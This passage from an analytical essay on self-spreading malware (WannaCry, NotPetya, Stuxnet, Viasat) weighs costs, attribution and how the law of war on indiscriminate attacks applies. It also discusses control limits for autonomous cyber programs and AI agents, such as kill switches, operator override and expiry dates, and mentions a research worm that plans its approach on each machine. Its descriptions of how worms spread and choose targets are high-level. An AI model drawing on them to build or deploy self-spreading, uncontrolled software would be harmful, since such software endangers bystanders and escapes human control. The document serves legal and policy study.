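The off switch came too late for many NHS trusts. Of the 34 trusts locked out, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which NHS England believes WannaCry reached earlier in the day. Another 21 trusts had systems that contacted the web address, but no one there was locked out. Some of these contacts probably came from infections that the off switch had made harmless, but others may have come from security staff testing the address. The National Audit Office says the attack was stopped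 in the evening, while Hutchins says he registered the address in the afternoon and understood the effect that evening.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) put the cost of WannaCry to the NHS at £92 million. Lost patient care accounted for £19 million and IT work for £73 million, with nearly all of the IT work done after the attack. These figures are rough because nobody had collected cost data systematically. Officials assumed that the NHS had lost 1 per cent of a normal week's care, and they estimated the IT work from each organisation's size and how badly it was disrupted. The proportions are still plausible, and they suggest that repair can cost several times as much as the interruption.

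Much of this was avoidable. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the body responsible for the health service's national IT systems, had told trusts to apply Microsoft's patch, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware, began encrypting hard drives in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It entered through an update to MeDoc, a tax accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Analysts soon suspected that the ransom demand was a disguise.

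The closest thing NotPetya had to a limit on spread was its entry point, the Ukrainian tax software MeDoc. The first victims were therefore organisations that did business in Ukraine, but these included foreign companies whose internal networks extended well beyond the country. NotPetya had no equivalent of Stuxnet's test for the right equipment, and it damaged computers regardless of which country they were in. As Rovner points out, it lacked the checks that had kept Stuxnet from damaging machines it reached by mistake, and it did real harm to third parties.

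The Danish shipping company Maersk put its losses from NotPetya at $200 million to $300 million in lost revenue and clean-up costs, according to a review by the Council on Foreign Relations. Fortune (2018) reports that the company had to replace tens of thousands of PCs and servers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* gives a loss of 1.3 to 1.9 billion kroner, but this is roughly the same range in Danish currency, so it is not independent support for the dollar figure. It also reports that the attack affected loading and unloading at 76 ports.

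Merck, the American drug company, reported losses of $300 million for the third quarter of 2017 and expected a similar amount for the fourth. Later tallies put its total losses at about $870 million. The attack shut down production, and Merck had to borrow HPV vaccine from a US government emergency stockpile. Neither company had any obvious connection to the conflict between Russia and Ukraine beyond doing business in the region.

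#### The $10 billion figure

The most familiar estimate of NotPetya's total damage, $10 billion, comes from the White House, which did not publish a breakdown. In late 2017 the security company Cybereason could find only $1.2 billion in losses that companies had reported by then. Six of the largest corporate victims (Merck, FedEx, Saint-Gobain, Maersk, Mondelez and Reckitt Benckiser) account for about $2.3 billion. The other $7.7 billion would have to come from smaller companies, businesses that don't publish their losses, and Ukraine's public sector. That is possible, but nobody has shown it publicly, so $10 billion is best treated as an informed guess.

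The $10 billion figure also fits badly with the common claim that 80 per cent of the damage was in Ukraine, which Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) attributes to the security company ESET. If that meant 80 per cent of the financial loss, only $2 billion would be left for the rest of the world, less than the combined losses of those six companies, all of which are based outside Ukraine. CCDCOE gives 80 per cent as Ukraine's share of the affected systems. That reading makes more sense, because a large part of the known financial loss fell on foreign companies.

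#### Who was responsible

Ukraine attributed NotPetya to Russia. On 15 February 2018 Britain publicly blamed the Russian military, and the White House did the same hours later. Russia denied it and pointed out that the program had infected Russian computers as well. This is a weak defence, because a program that doesn't check where it is running can easily damage its author's own country, and Russian companies have many links with Ukrainian ones.

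The attribution of NotPetya doesn't show what the attackers expected. They may have meant to hurt only Ukraine, and that limit failed because they misjudged how far its business networks extended. Or they may have foreseen the damage abroad and not cared, in which case there was hardly any limit in the first place.

### Viasat: harm without copying

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat. Several thousand customers in Ukraine lost their connections, and so did tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States later held Russia responsible.

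The attackers reached the modems through the network they all depended on, and no modem infected another. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, but technicians could not monitor or reset them remotely until the turbines had new modems or another connection.

A rule against self-copying would have made no difference here. To spare the turbines, the attackers would have needed a list of who else used the network and for what.

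### Can precise knowledge keep an attack on its target?

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin argued in 2017 that software weapons do not have to be indiscriminate. Under their two conditions, the attacker must be able to direct the weapon at explicitly designated targets, and the weapon must minimize significant harm to everyone else.

Bellovin, Landau and Lin think that meeting either condition takes intelligence about the target as well as good design, because the program has to recognise the right place when it gets there. Its makers therefore need to know beforehand the target's technical details, ideally down to the serial numbers of its parts, and which other systems depend on it. They think this usually takes much more intelligence than a physical attack does. A program that has to work without a person steering it must gather some of that intelligence itself, much as a guided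 bomb might use a camera to look for children near the target. They add that the way a program spreads must not itself cause major disruption, and say that Stuxnet easily passes this test but the Morris worm would have failed it.

They support the argument with the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, Natanz, and Sony Pictures in 2014, which did little damage beyond their targets. These attacks are weaker evidence about autonomous agents than they appear, because only Stuxnet, used at Natanz, had to find its target on its own. In Estonia and Georgia the attackers flooded sites they had chosen with traffic, and at Sony people spent months inside the network deciding what to destroy.

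In *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, the security specialist Dave Aitel (2016) objects mainly that a draft of the paper lumps spying together with attack. A program that steals data raises different problems from one that wrecks centrifuges, and Aitel thinks policy built on a definition covering both will be incoherent. The published version uses different words for the two but still treats stealing data as something a weapon's payload might do.

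Aitel thinks the paper understates how precisely attackers can aim software, since a program can apply far more selective conditions than a conventional weapon can. But he also thinks its idea of a target is too neat. An operation might be aimed at everyone who visits a certain website. The attacker can define that target clearly without knowing how many people it includes or where they are, so targeting becomes a matter of probability.

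Stuxnet supports both sides. Its makers used detailed knowledge of Natanz to keep the payload idle on tens of thousands of other computers, as Bellovin, Landau and Lin would predict. The spread was less predictable. Symantec found that the March 2010 version produced 69 per cent of the infections it could trace, while a nearly identical version from April produced far fewer, even though the makers had released both at the same organisation. The incomplete sample may account for some of the gap. Symantec's other explanation is that the March version happened to start in a department with laxer security, which the makers could not have foreseen from information about centrifuges.

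To limit the malware's effects, the makers had to know one plant extremely well, which is realistic for a state. To limit its spread, they would have had to know about everyone who exchanged files with the plant's contractors, and everyone who exchanged files with those people. Perhaps nobody could gather that information, which is a good reason to put the strictest condition on the payload. A strict payload condition does not help, however, when the harm comes from the spreading itself, as it did with Slammer, or from systems that depend on the target.

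WannaCry is weak evidence about whether precise targeting is possible, because its creators apparently didn't attempt it. They wanted ransoms, and almost any computer would do. NotPetya is a harder case for Bellovin, Landau and Lin, because their definition allows a target to be as large as a nation. If the target was Ukraine, about 80 per cent of the affected systems were there, and NotPetya might seem to roughly satisfy the first condition. But with a target that broad, nearly all the protection for bystanders has to come from the second condition, which NotPetya plainly fails because it contained nothing to protect them.

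Aitel's argument about reuse was weaker. He dismissed the fear that others would repurpose captured cyber weapons, and asked whether anyone had built another Stuxnet from the original code. Less than a year later, WannaCry and NotPetya both used a leaked tool that allegedly came from the NSA. The tool was leaked rather than recovered by a victim after an attack, so this doesn't refute his narrower point about Stuxnet's code. But whoever made the tool could not control how it was used in WannaCry and NotPetya, and any limits on its original use no longer applied.

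| Case | Limit on spread | Limit on effects | Means of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Local networks and removable drives; three infections per USB stick | Payload acted only on matching industrial equipment | Expiry date of 24 June 2012 | About 100,000 computers infected by September 2010; known destruction only at Natanz |
| WannaCry | 24 hours of searching before a restart | None by design | Web-address check, triggered by a researcher | A few hundred thousand systems disrupted before the stop; perhaps 2–3 million more reached without disruption |
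| NotPetya | Entry through Ukrainian accounting software | No check for a target | No worldwide off switch | About 80 per cent of affected systems in Ukraine; about $2.3 billion in losses at six foreign companies |

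## The legal ban on attacks whose effects cannot be limited

In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya, a program that damaged computers wherever it spread, and both called it indiscriminate. The word fits in its everyday sense, but it has a narrower meaning in the law of war, which governs how the sides in an armed conflict may fight. Lawyers disagree about whether NotPetya meets that narrower definition.

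### What Article 51 forbids

The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It requires the parties to a conflict to direct their operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. In the text that the United Nations publishes, Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks and lists three kinds, which lawyers call limbs:

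- (a) attacks that nobody has directed at a specific military objective;
- (b) attacks with a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at one;
- (c) attacks with a method or means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited as required by this Protocol".

Limb (a) concerns what the attackers did. A gunner with an accurate gun breaks it by firing into a town without choosing a target. Limb (b) concerns the weapon, such as a rocket too inaccurate to hit any target its crew chooses. Limb (c) is the most important for worms because it covers weapons that may well reach their target but whose effects spread beyond it.

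This limb is also the vaguest of the three. *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary law, notes that the wording leaves open what the required limits are. Judging by how states have applied the rule, the ICRC thinks it covers weapons whose effects nobody can control in time and space and which are likely to hit both soldiers and civilians. Under all three limbs, the Protocol also requires that the attack be, as a result, of a kind that hits military and civilian things without distinction. Losing control of a program is therefore not enough to break the rule, and much of the argument about malware is over whether an infected computer counts as a civilian object that has been hit.

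Article 51(5)(b), the proportionality rule, prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. If an army accurately aims a program at a radar station, knowing that it will also cut the power to some nearby houses, the attack may pass all three limbs and still fail this test. The Protocol calls disproportionate attacks indiscriminate too. A valuable enough target can justify some civilian harm under the proportionality rule, but no military advantage can excuse an attack that fails one of the three limbs. In a written submission, the ICRC (2020) describes the duty to attack only military objectives as absolute, regardless of what is feasible.

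Proportionality also depends on what the attackers could expect beforehand. Releasing a worm may therefore be unlawful even if it does little harm, and a disaster they could not have foreseen might not make the release unlawful.

#### Which states the rules bind

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The Protocol therefore does not bind the United States or Israel, which most accounts hold responsible for Stuxnet, or Iran, which was the target.

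Customary law fills this gap, because a rule that states generally follow and accept as law binds all of them. The ICRC concludes that all three limbs are customary law in civil wars as well as wars between states, and it found no official practice to the contrary. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, reach the same conclusion about proportionality.

Limb (c) has slightly less support than the other two. Two later treaty texts, on mines and booby traps, repeat the definition of indiscriminate attacks but leave out limb (c). Delegates adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France cast the only vote against, fearing that the complexity of paragraph 4 would hamper a country defending itself against invasion, but later ratified the Protocol without a reservation on this point.

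### Indiscriminate by nature or by use

Some weapons, such as anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons, are unlawful however carefully an army uses them (ICRC, 2017). Others are unlawful only in certain uses. For example, whether an army may drop incendiary bombs from aircraft depends on how many civilians are near the target.

A biological agent is the clearest case of a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. An army could release a germ over a barracks and infect only the soldiers it targeted, but those soldiers could then infect their families, and the army couldn't control the spread. The ICRC cites a US Air Force manual that uses biological weapons to illustrate effects that escape the attacker's control.

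Mines are harder to classify. A mine stays where somebody put it, but it explodes under whoever steps on it, perhaps years after the war. An army can reduce the danger by fencing and marking the minefield or increase it by scattering mines over farmland, so the harm seems to depend on how the mines are used. The 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, which the ICRC lists among the treaties that ban particular weapons, prohibits the states that joined it from using anti-personnel mines at all.

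A worm spreads from host to host like a germ, and a conditional payload stays inactive until triggered, like a mine. But the worm's makers write the trigger and can make it far more selective than a footstep. Stuxnet behaved roughly like a germ that infects thousands of people but makes only one general ill, which would be hard to call indiscriminate.

Rule 105 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, bans means of cyber warfare that are indiscriminate by nature. These are means that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law of armed conflict requires. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) argues that the distinction between weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that are used indiscriminately makes no sense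 for self-spreading programs. Nobody steers such a program after release, so its design determines how it behaves.

That is mostly right, but attackers still choose where to release the code. Kaminska and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that Stuxnet's makers first had an insider deliver it directly to Natanz, and that it spread abroad only after they started sending a modified version through outside contractors. Both the code and the starting point had changed, and a lawyer could reasonably call the change in starting point a matter of how the weapon was used.

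### Does an infected computer count as attacked?

Article 51(4) applies only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Lawyers accept that an act can count as violent because of its results, so code can qualify. *“Attack” as a Term of Art in International Law* (Schmitt, 2012) distinguishes an attack in this sense, a military operation that must comply with the rules on targeting, from an "armed attack", which belongs to a different body of law and entitles a state to use force in self-defence.

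#### Infections that do nothing

CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, an analysis by the legal scholar Kubo Mačák, considers an imaginary program much like Stuxnet. The program copies itself through civilian networks and looks for a controller that several armies use to maintain their equipment. If it finds one, it makes the maintenance machines damage the equipment. If not, it tries to spread further and shuts itself down on that computer. Each infected computer slows down briefly.

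Mačák thinks the program passes limb (b) because its makers designed it to pick out military equipment. Under limb (c), the side effects on civilian computers would not, in his view, amount to attacks on their own, because a brief slowdown is only an inconvenience. The program would be unlawful if its spread inevitably did more serious harm. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise finds no violation where "Stuxnet-like malware" spreads widely but damages only specific enemy equipment.

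Even states that define attack broadly tend to agree that harmless infections don't qualify. In the statements collected in CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, Germany and Costa Rica both exclude operations that merely enter a network and copy data. Pakistan comes closest to an exception, since it counts uses of cyber weapons that undermine the confidentiality of critical civilian infrastructure as attacks, which might cover a quiet infection at a power company.

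A worm that infects civilian machines but does nothing there probably does not count as an attack on them under the law, even if removing it takes effort. France treats a temporary effect as an attack if the victim has to act to restore the system, for example by reinstalling a network, but only if the system had stopped providing its service. So even under France's view, an owner who loses a day's work wiping a working computer to remove an idle worm has not suffered an attack.

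#### Loss of function

States disagree much more about whether a program that disables computers without physically damaging them counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states that had mentioned the notion of attack in their published positions. Six appear to require physical harm or something equivalent, twelve take a broader view in which disabling a system can be enough, and six leave the matter open. Most of the world's states have taken no position.

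Israel gives the fullest defence of the physical test. It points out that states have never treated jamming, psychological warfare or economic sanctions as attacks, and it sees no special rule for computers. On this view, cutting the electricity at a military airfield is an attack if the attacker expects it to make an aircraft crash, but not if the only expected effect is the loss of power. Denmark also requires injury, death or physical damage.

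France counts an operation as an attack if the targeted system no longer provides the service it was installed for, even temporarily. Costa Rica counts encryption by ransomware, even though the owner may get the files back. The ICRC also counts an operation designed to disable a computer or a network. Ireland argues that under a narrow definition of attack, an operation to disable a civilian electricity or banking network might escape essential rules that protect civilians.

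Scholars are similarly divided. Schmitt, who edited the *Tallinn Manual*, is the best-known advocate of the physical test, and the Manual's version includes a loss of function if repairing it requires replacing physical parts. Biggio, Ido Kilovaty, Laurent Gisel, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Knut Dörmann favour a broader definition.

The count of states depends partly on how their definitions are read. New Zealand's definition covers physical damage, "including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic read this as permanent loss and put New Zealand with the restrictive states, while CCDCOE lists it among the states for which disabling a target can be enough to count as an attack. Britain, also counted as restrictive, says only that the effects must be the same as or similar to those of an ordinary attack.

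#### Loss of data

A similar dispute concerns whether data is an object that the law can protect, and even fewer states have joined it. Biggio and Kastelic found 11, of which seven regard data as an object, two don't and two are undecided. Israel, one of the two that don't, reasons that an object has always meant something visible and tangible. The scholar Ori Pomson also holds that data isn't an object, while Heather Harrison Dinniss and Mačák argue that it can be. The ICRC regards the question as unresolved, but warns that excluding medical records, tax records and bank accounts would create a serious gap in protection.

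Biggio and Kastelic use a hypothetical cyber operation to show why it matters whether data counts as an object. Attackers target a power grid that supplies two data centres, one military and one civilian, with a program that deletes data. If they expect fires, everybody agrees that this is an attack, but only the states that treat data as an object would count the lost civilian records when weighing proportionality. If they expect deletion without physical damage, the states that don't treat data as an object would not consider it an attack. Under the broader view it is an attack, and it is indiscriminate if the program spreads uncontrollably through civilian and military data.

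The physical test is less narrow than this example suggests, because foreseeable indirect harm also counts. Denmark and the United States are among the states that have said so. If an attack on a power grid will foreseeably kill patients in intensive care, it counts as an attack on either view. Harm to people who depend on a system can therefore matter in law even if their own systems are never infected. The disagreement is about banks, tax offices and shipping companies, where a failure can cause large financial losses without injuring anyone. The broader view protects civilians better in these cases, but Israel's view better fits what states understood an attack to be before computers mattered. Neither side can yet claim that most states agree with it.

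Some limits apply even to operations that fall short of an attack. In a position paper reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel accepts that armed forces must consider the danger to civilians in every military operation.

### How the malware cases fare

No court has applied Article 51 to Stuxnet, WannaCry or NotPetya. The existing assessments come from scholars. Several steps below are inferences from the rules, and they assume, for the sake of argument, that each program was part of an armed conflict.

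#### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was an attack on any definition, since it broke centrifuges. Its makers certainly aimed it at a specific place, but it passes limb (a) only if that place, Natanz, was a military objective. That requires uranium enrichment there to have made an effective contribution to military action, and the *Tallinn Manual*'s comment on Stuxnet-like malware does not settle whether it did.

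Limb (b) is easier. Mačák's reasoning about the imaginary program also applies to Stuxnet, because Stuxnet's payload acted only on equipment that matched its target. Under the *Tallinn Manual*, malware of this type does not violate limb (c). Kaminska and colleagues also judge Stuxnet discriminate, but under a standard they propose, not under Article 51. They mention that Chevron, the American oil company, found the worm on its systems but suffered no damage.

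The favourable conclusion on limb (c) assumes that tens of thousands of infections were only inconveniences. The early version was built to crash infected computers after 20 days, which slightly weakens that assumption. Restarting an office computer is trivial, but the makers could not know what every infected machine was doing. Still, the known harm was small, and proportionality would probably depend on the value of the target.

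#### WannaCry

WannaCry seems to fit all three limbs of the definition of an indiscriminate attack, though this is an inference. Its creators wanted ransoms from anyone, so they did not direct it at a military objective, and the program had no means of finding one. Its effects reached wherever it could spread.

CCDCOE says that an effective kill switch supports the view that malware is not indiscriminate by nature, because it lets the attacker limit the effects if something goes wrong. The web address that stopped WannaCry is poor evidence under limb (c) that its creators could limit its effects, because they probably never meant the address as a kill switch.

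Whether WannaCry counts as an attack depends on the definition. Under Costa Rica's, it would, because it encrypted files. Israel's test would require showing that physical harm was foreseeable, perhaps in hospitals. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but that wouldn't settle the matter, because the test is based on what the attackers could expect.

#### NotPetya

Schmitt and Jeffrey Biller, a US Air Force lawyer, assessed NotPetya within weeks of its release. According to CyberScoop's *Tallinn Manual author*, they concluded that it was probably a war crime if Russia was behind it and it qualified as an attack. They thought that banks, media organisations and civilian healthcare networks would rarely be military objectives. Power companies and airports might serve the armed forces as well as civilians, but Schmitt and Biller saw no evidence that hitting them brought a military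 advantage. If they were right, NotPetya fails limb (a).

Biller also thought NotPetya was an uncontrollable weapon. With malware that copies itself, he said, "You have no control", and he took NotPetya's spread to other countries as proof. His claim is too broad, because Stuxnet also copied itself and its makers kept control of the damage. It is much more convincing for NotPetya, since nothing in the program limited the damage once it had spread.

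It is less clear whether limb (b) applies. Kaminska and colleagues report that the attackers had collected the registration numbers of organisations using the Ukrainian tax software, and interpret this as a sign that the attackers wanted the program to spread widely. With those numbers, the attackers could probably have told one organisation from another. If they could have aimed the program and chose not to, that fits limb (a) better than limb (b). Limb (c) still applies to the version they released, because its effects spread through company networks into other countries.

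Britain and the United States have since blamed Russia, which does much to satisfy the first condition. It is still unclear whether the second is met. NotPetya made computers unusable, so France and Costa Rica should regard it as an attack. Israel probably would not, unless physical harm was foreseeable. Under the *Tallinn Manual*'s test, it would matter whether victims had to replace hardware or chose to because that was quicker.

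Governments have avoided the question of whether NotPetya was legal. The White House promised "international consequences" for the attack, and Tom Bossert, then President Trump's homeland security adviser, said that malware spreading "recklessly, without bounds" violated every standard of proportionality and discrimination. Those standards come from the law of war, but Kaminska and colleagues found that no state had formally declared NotPetya a breach of international law.

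### Outside armed conflict

The rules in Article 51 apply only in armed conflict, and most of the malware in this history spread in peacetime. As far as is known, nobody released the Morris worm, Code Red or WannaCry as part of a war. Stuxnet is a borderline case, because it destroyed equipment in a country with which its presumed makers were not openly at war. The ICRC's *International humanitarian law and policy on Cyber operations and harmful information* notes that the operations that showed how malware can spread worldwide took place mainly outside armed conflicts.

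A cyber operation might start an armed conflict by itself, but probably only if it caused death, injury or physical damage. Biller told CyberScoop that there is less agreement about operations that permanently disable something without damaging it, and none about operations that disable it temporarily.

NotPetya is different because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. Kaminska and colleagues argue that the law of war didn't easily apply to it because it fell below the threshold of a use of force. Schmitt and Biller agree that it was too small to be a use of force, but they apply the law of war because a conflict already existed. Their argument is stronger, since an operation during a war doesn't have to be serious enough to have started one. The Protocol also covers attacks "in whatever territory conducted", so damage in Denmark or the United States isn't excluded just because those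 countries were not fighting. The gap in the law is therefore narrower for NotPetya than Kaminska and colleagues suggest, but it remains wide for WannaCry.

#### A proposed rule for peacetime

Kaminska and colleagues want to close the gap with a norm, a standard of responsible behaviour that states would accept without a binding treaty. Under the norm, states should design cyber operations so that they don't inflict damage indiscriminately. Destroyed data would count as damage. The norm would also cover negligence, so a state could not excuse itself by blaming a coding error or an unforeseen interaction between systems.

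States would review each operation before launching it. Afterwards, outsiders could analyze the malware to judge whether its makers had complied. The decisive evidence of a breach would be that the malware spreads and has no way to tell its target from other systems before the payload acts. Spreading alone would not be a breach. An entry point that opens thousands of networks at once would also count against the makers. Stuxnet met this standard, but NotPetya did not.

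The idea has some diplomatic support. In 2020 Switzerland complained to a UN working group about cyber tools that states or others had used at random, causing unintended harm. Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands wanted the group's report to mention the risks of automation. But the report needed consensus, and the final version in March 2021 dropped the point. It appears only in a summary by the chair. A state that is unwilling to see the concern in a report may also be unwilling to follow a norm based on it.

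Kaminska and colleagues accept Gary Brown and Andrew Metcalf's argument that repeating a formal legal review each time somebody edits a program would be impractical, but the same objection applies to their own review before launch. A small edit can matter a great deal, as it did when somebody corrected the flaw that had kept Code Red small. A state could limit the review to edits that change how a program spreads or chooses targets, but someone would still have to decide which edits do that.

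More seriously, the norm deliberately drops the distinction between lawful and unlawful targets. A program that found one civilian hospital and destroyed only its records would be perfectly discriminate. Other rules might forbid that attack, but this one would not, and a government could cite the attack's precision as evidence of responsible conduct. The law of war avoids this result by first requiring that the target be military.

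The norm's focus on the payload also fits some of the earlier cases badly. Slammer had no malicious payload, and its traffic did the damage, so an examiner could not look for a check that runs before the payload acts. The general wording about indiscriminate damage could apply to a state that released such a worm, but the proposed test would also need to cover the load from spreading and who else depends on the targeted network. The attackers who disabled Viasat's modems had chosen one network, but the attack also caused trouble at German wind farms that relied on it.

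Kaminska and colleagues left AI out of their 2021 analysis because they thought the debate about AI-driven attacks was somewhat overhyped, and that ordinary automation served most attackers well enough. Their method of judging a program afterwards suits malware whose conditions for causing damage can be read in its code. The worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built in 2026 works out its approach at each machine. If a model also chose what to damage, investigators could examine all of the program's code and still not know what it would have done on the next computer.

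## What the law asks of those who release an autonomous program

If nobody can tell from a program's code what it will do on the next computer, the law has to regulate the people who build and launch it. Article 51 bans attacks whose effects nobody can limit, but it doesn't specify what a programmer must build or a commander must check. Lawyers supply that detail through *due diligence*, a duty to make every reasonable effort to prevent a harm. The idea dates from nineteenth-century disputes about neutral states and the treatment of foreigners. Because the duty concerns conduct more than results, a state breaches it by skipping a required check even if no harm follows, but may have met it if civilians were harmed despite every reasonable step.

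Legal writers use the term *autonomous cyber capabilities* for software that carries out cyber operations without real-time human control. The term covers both programs that follow fixed instructions and AI agents that adapt to what they find. NotPetya seems to fit the definition, since it spread and encrypted drives without anyone controlling it while Russia and Ukraine were fighting, though some scholars say there is no public report of anyone using such a capability in an armed conflict.

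These scholars worry particularly about self-copying. A state might let a program copy itself so that it is more likely to reach a well-protected target, as Stuxnet's makers did. But the program could also spread to hospitals or power companies and disable them, and the other side might escalate the conflict in response.

### Reviewing the program before anyone uses it

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. On one reading, software counts as a weapon if somebody designs it or intends to use it for an attack in the legal sense. The dispute over whether disabling a computer is an attack therefore affects which programs get a review. A state that thinks an attack must cause physical harm could decide that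 a program built to wipe office computers doesn't need one.

Reviewers have to consider a program's normal and expected uses, not every conceivable misuse. For a worm, normal use includes spreading, so a serious review should cover the machines between the release point and the target as well as the target.

The legal scholars Tattersall and Copeland divide a review into nine steps. Reviewers begin with technical facts, such as how predictable the program is, what safeguards it has and how it interacts with its surroundings and its operators. They then determine its normal use, test that use against the prohibitions and end with a formal decision. Another scholar, Lewis, lists sixteen properties to examine in weapons that use AI, including whether the system improvises, what it depends on and whether people could later reconstruct what it did.

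A change in how a weapon functions calls for a new review. The review is hardest for a program that learns after its release, because reviewers would have to assess a version that doesn't exist until the program is already running on other people's machines.

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, but lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside it, such as the United States. The ICRC thinks every state must check its weapons, because every state has to ensure respect for the law of war. Only a few states have publicly reviewed any cyber capability, so outsiders can hardly judge how strict these reviews are.

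### Precautions, and what built-in limits can do

Article 57 requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, including those that fall short of an attack. Before an attack, they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means that keep civilian harm low. They must call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account.

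Complying with the law in a cyber operation means gathering a great deal of information. Commanders may need a map of the enemy's network and the civilian networks around it. Such a map is hard to complete, as Stuxnet's spread beyond Natanz showed.

Designers can also write limits into the program, which lawyers call *operational constraints*. The scholars Coco and Dias suggest several for systems that use AI:

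- a switch-off that works after a set time or when a critical safety feature degrades;
- a way for operators to override the system or take it over;
- training to give priority to particularly reliable data;
- a minimum level of accuracy before the system decides or acts.

The scholar Perez would add limits from the debate about autonomous weapons, such as a defined target profile and restrictions on how much the system can learn by itself.

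The main disagreement is over whether such limits can replace a person's control. Scholars who have analyzed the question under due diligence think they can, but only in very narrow circumstances. Someone must have confirmed beforehand that the target is military, and the target must be easy to identify from technical data and completely disconnected from civilian infrastructure. The surroundings must be stable enough for the attackers to rule out any effect on civilians with certainty. The program must behave predictably and abort if there is any doubt. Even then, the attack must satisfy the proportionality rule.

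Some authors say Stuxnet would have met these conditions if it had been part of a war. That seems generous, because the conditions fit the isolated controllers at Natanz fairly well but not the tens of thousands of other computers the worm infected. A self-copying program has to meet the conditions everywhere it spreads, and few could do so on ordinary networks.

In all other cases, these scholars want a person to keep some control while the program runs. An AI agent needs closer supervision than a program with fixed instructions, and a defensive program that strikes back on its own needs closer supervision than a planned attack on a confirmed target. But some programs spread too fast for anyone to supervise, as the Slammer worm did. The scholars accept that human control counts as a precaution only where it reduces the risk. Where it can't, the sensible conclusion is that the attackers should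 use a slower program or not attack at all.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, applies similar reasoning to weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. Its users therefore don't know exactly what it will hit, when, or where.

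The law still requires people to judge whether each attack is lawful, and with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before they activate it. The ICRC concludes that users must assess every possible strike across the whole area and period in which the weapon is active. They must also allow for foreseeable changes, such as civilians driving into the area. Activating a weapon meant for troop carriers where civilian trucks could reasonably be expected to trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack, as would activating a weapon without knowing what might trigger it.

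Nobody can make such an assessment if the number of possible outcomes is unlimited. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that restricts where and how armed forces use autonomous weapons:

- The targets would have to be military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- There would be limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many times it can strike.
- Armed forces could use it only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
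- A person would have to be able to supervise it and deactivate it in time. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself.

The treaty would ban weapons that target people, as well as weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ICRC thinks weapons that use machine learning would likely fall under the second ban, especially if they can change how they work after activation. It compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

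In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation mechanism would not be enough to satisfy the duty of precaution. If another weapon would let a person step in before civilians were hurt, the law might require commanders to use that weapon.

Weapons treaties provide precedents for such limits. A 1907 convention on naval mines required mines to become harmless when those who laid them lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons that meet certain conditions, which include having fewer than ten submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target. Most states decided, however, that such limits did not protect civilians well enough from anti-personnel mines, and chose to ban those mines completely.

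#### From weapons to software

The ICRC's position paper concerns weapons, but some scholars apply its list to software by analogy. Perez, for example, thinks some of the limits proposed for autonomous weapons would carry over easily.

Some of these limits translate readily to software. A limit on duration corresponds to an expiry date, and a limit on the number of strikes corresponds to a cap on how many systems a program may damage. A limit on area is harder to translate, because computer networks don't follow the boundaries on a map. The hardest to translate is the restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as warships. Most servers and industrial controllers are civilian objects that become military only when somebody uses them for a military purpose, so applying this restriction strictly would rule out most attacks by autonomous software.

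It is also unclear what would count as a strike. If every infection counted, no worm's author could assess all the strikes in advance. If only the payload's action counted, Stuxnet's makers could have come close, because they knew what equipment would trigger the payload. The second reading is better, since most states that have addressed the point don't regard a harmless infection as an attack, but it would still have to cover harm caused by the spreading itself, as with Slammer.

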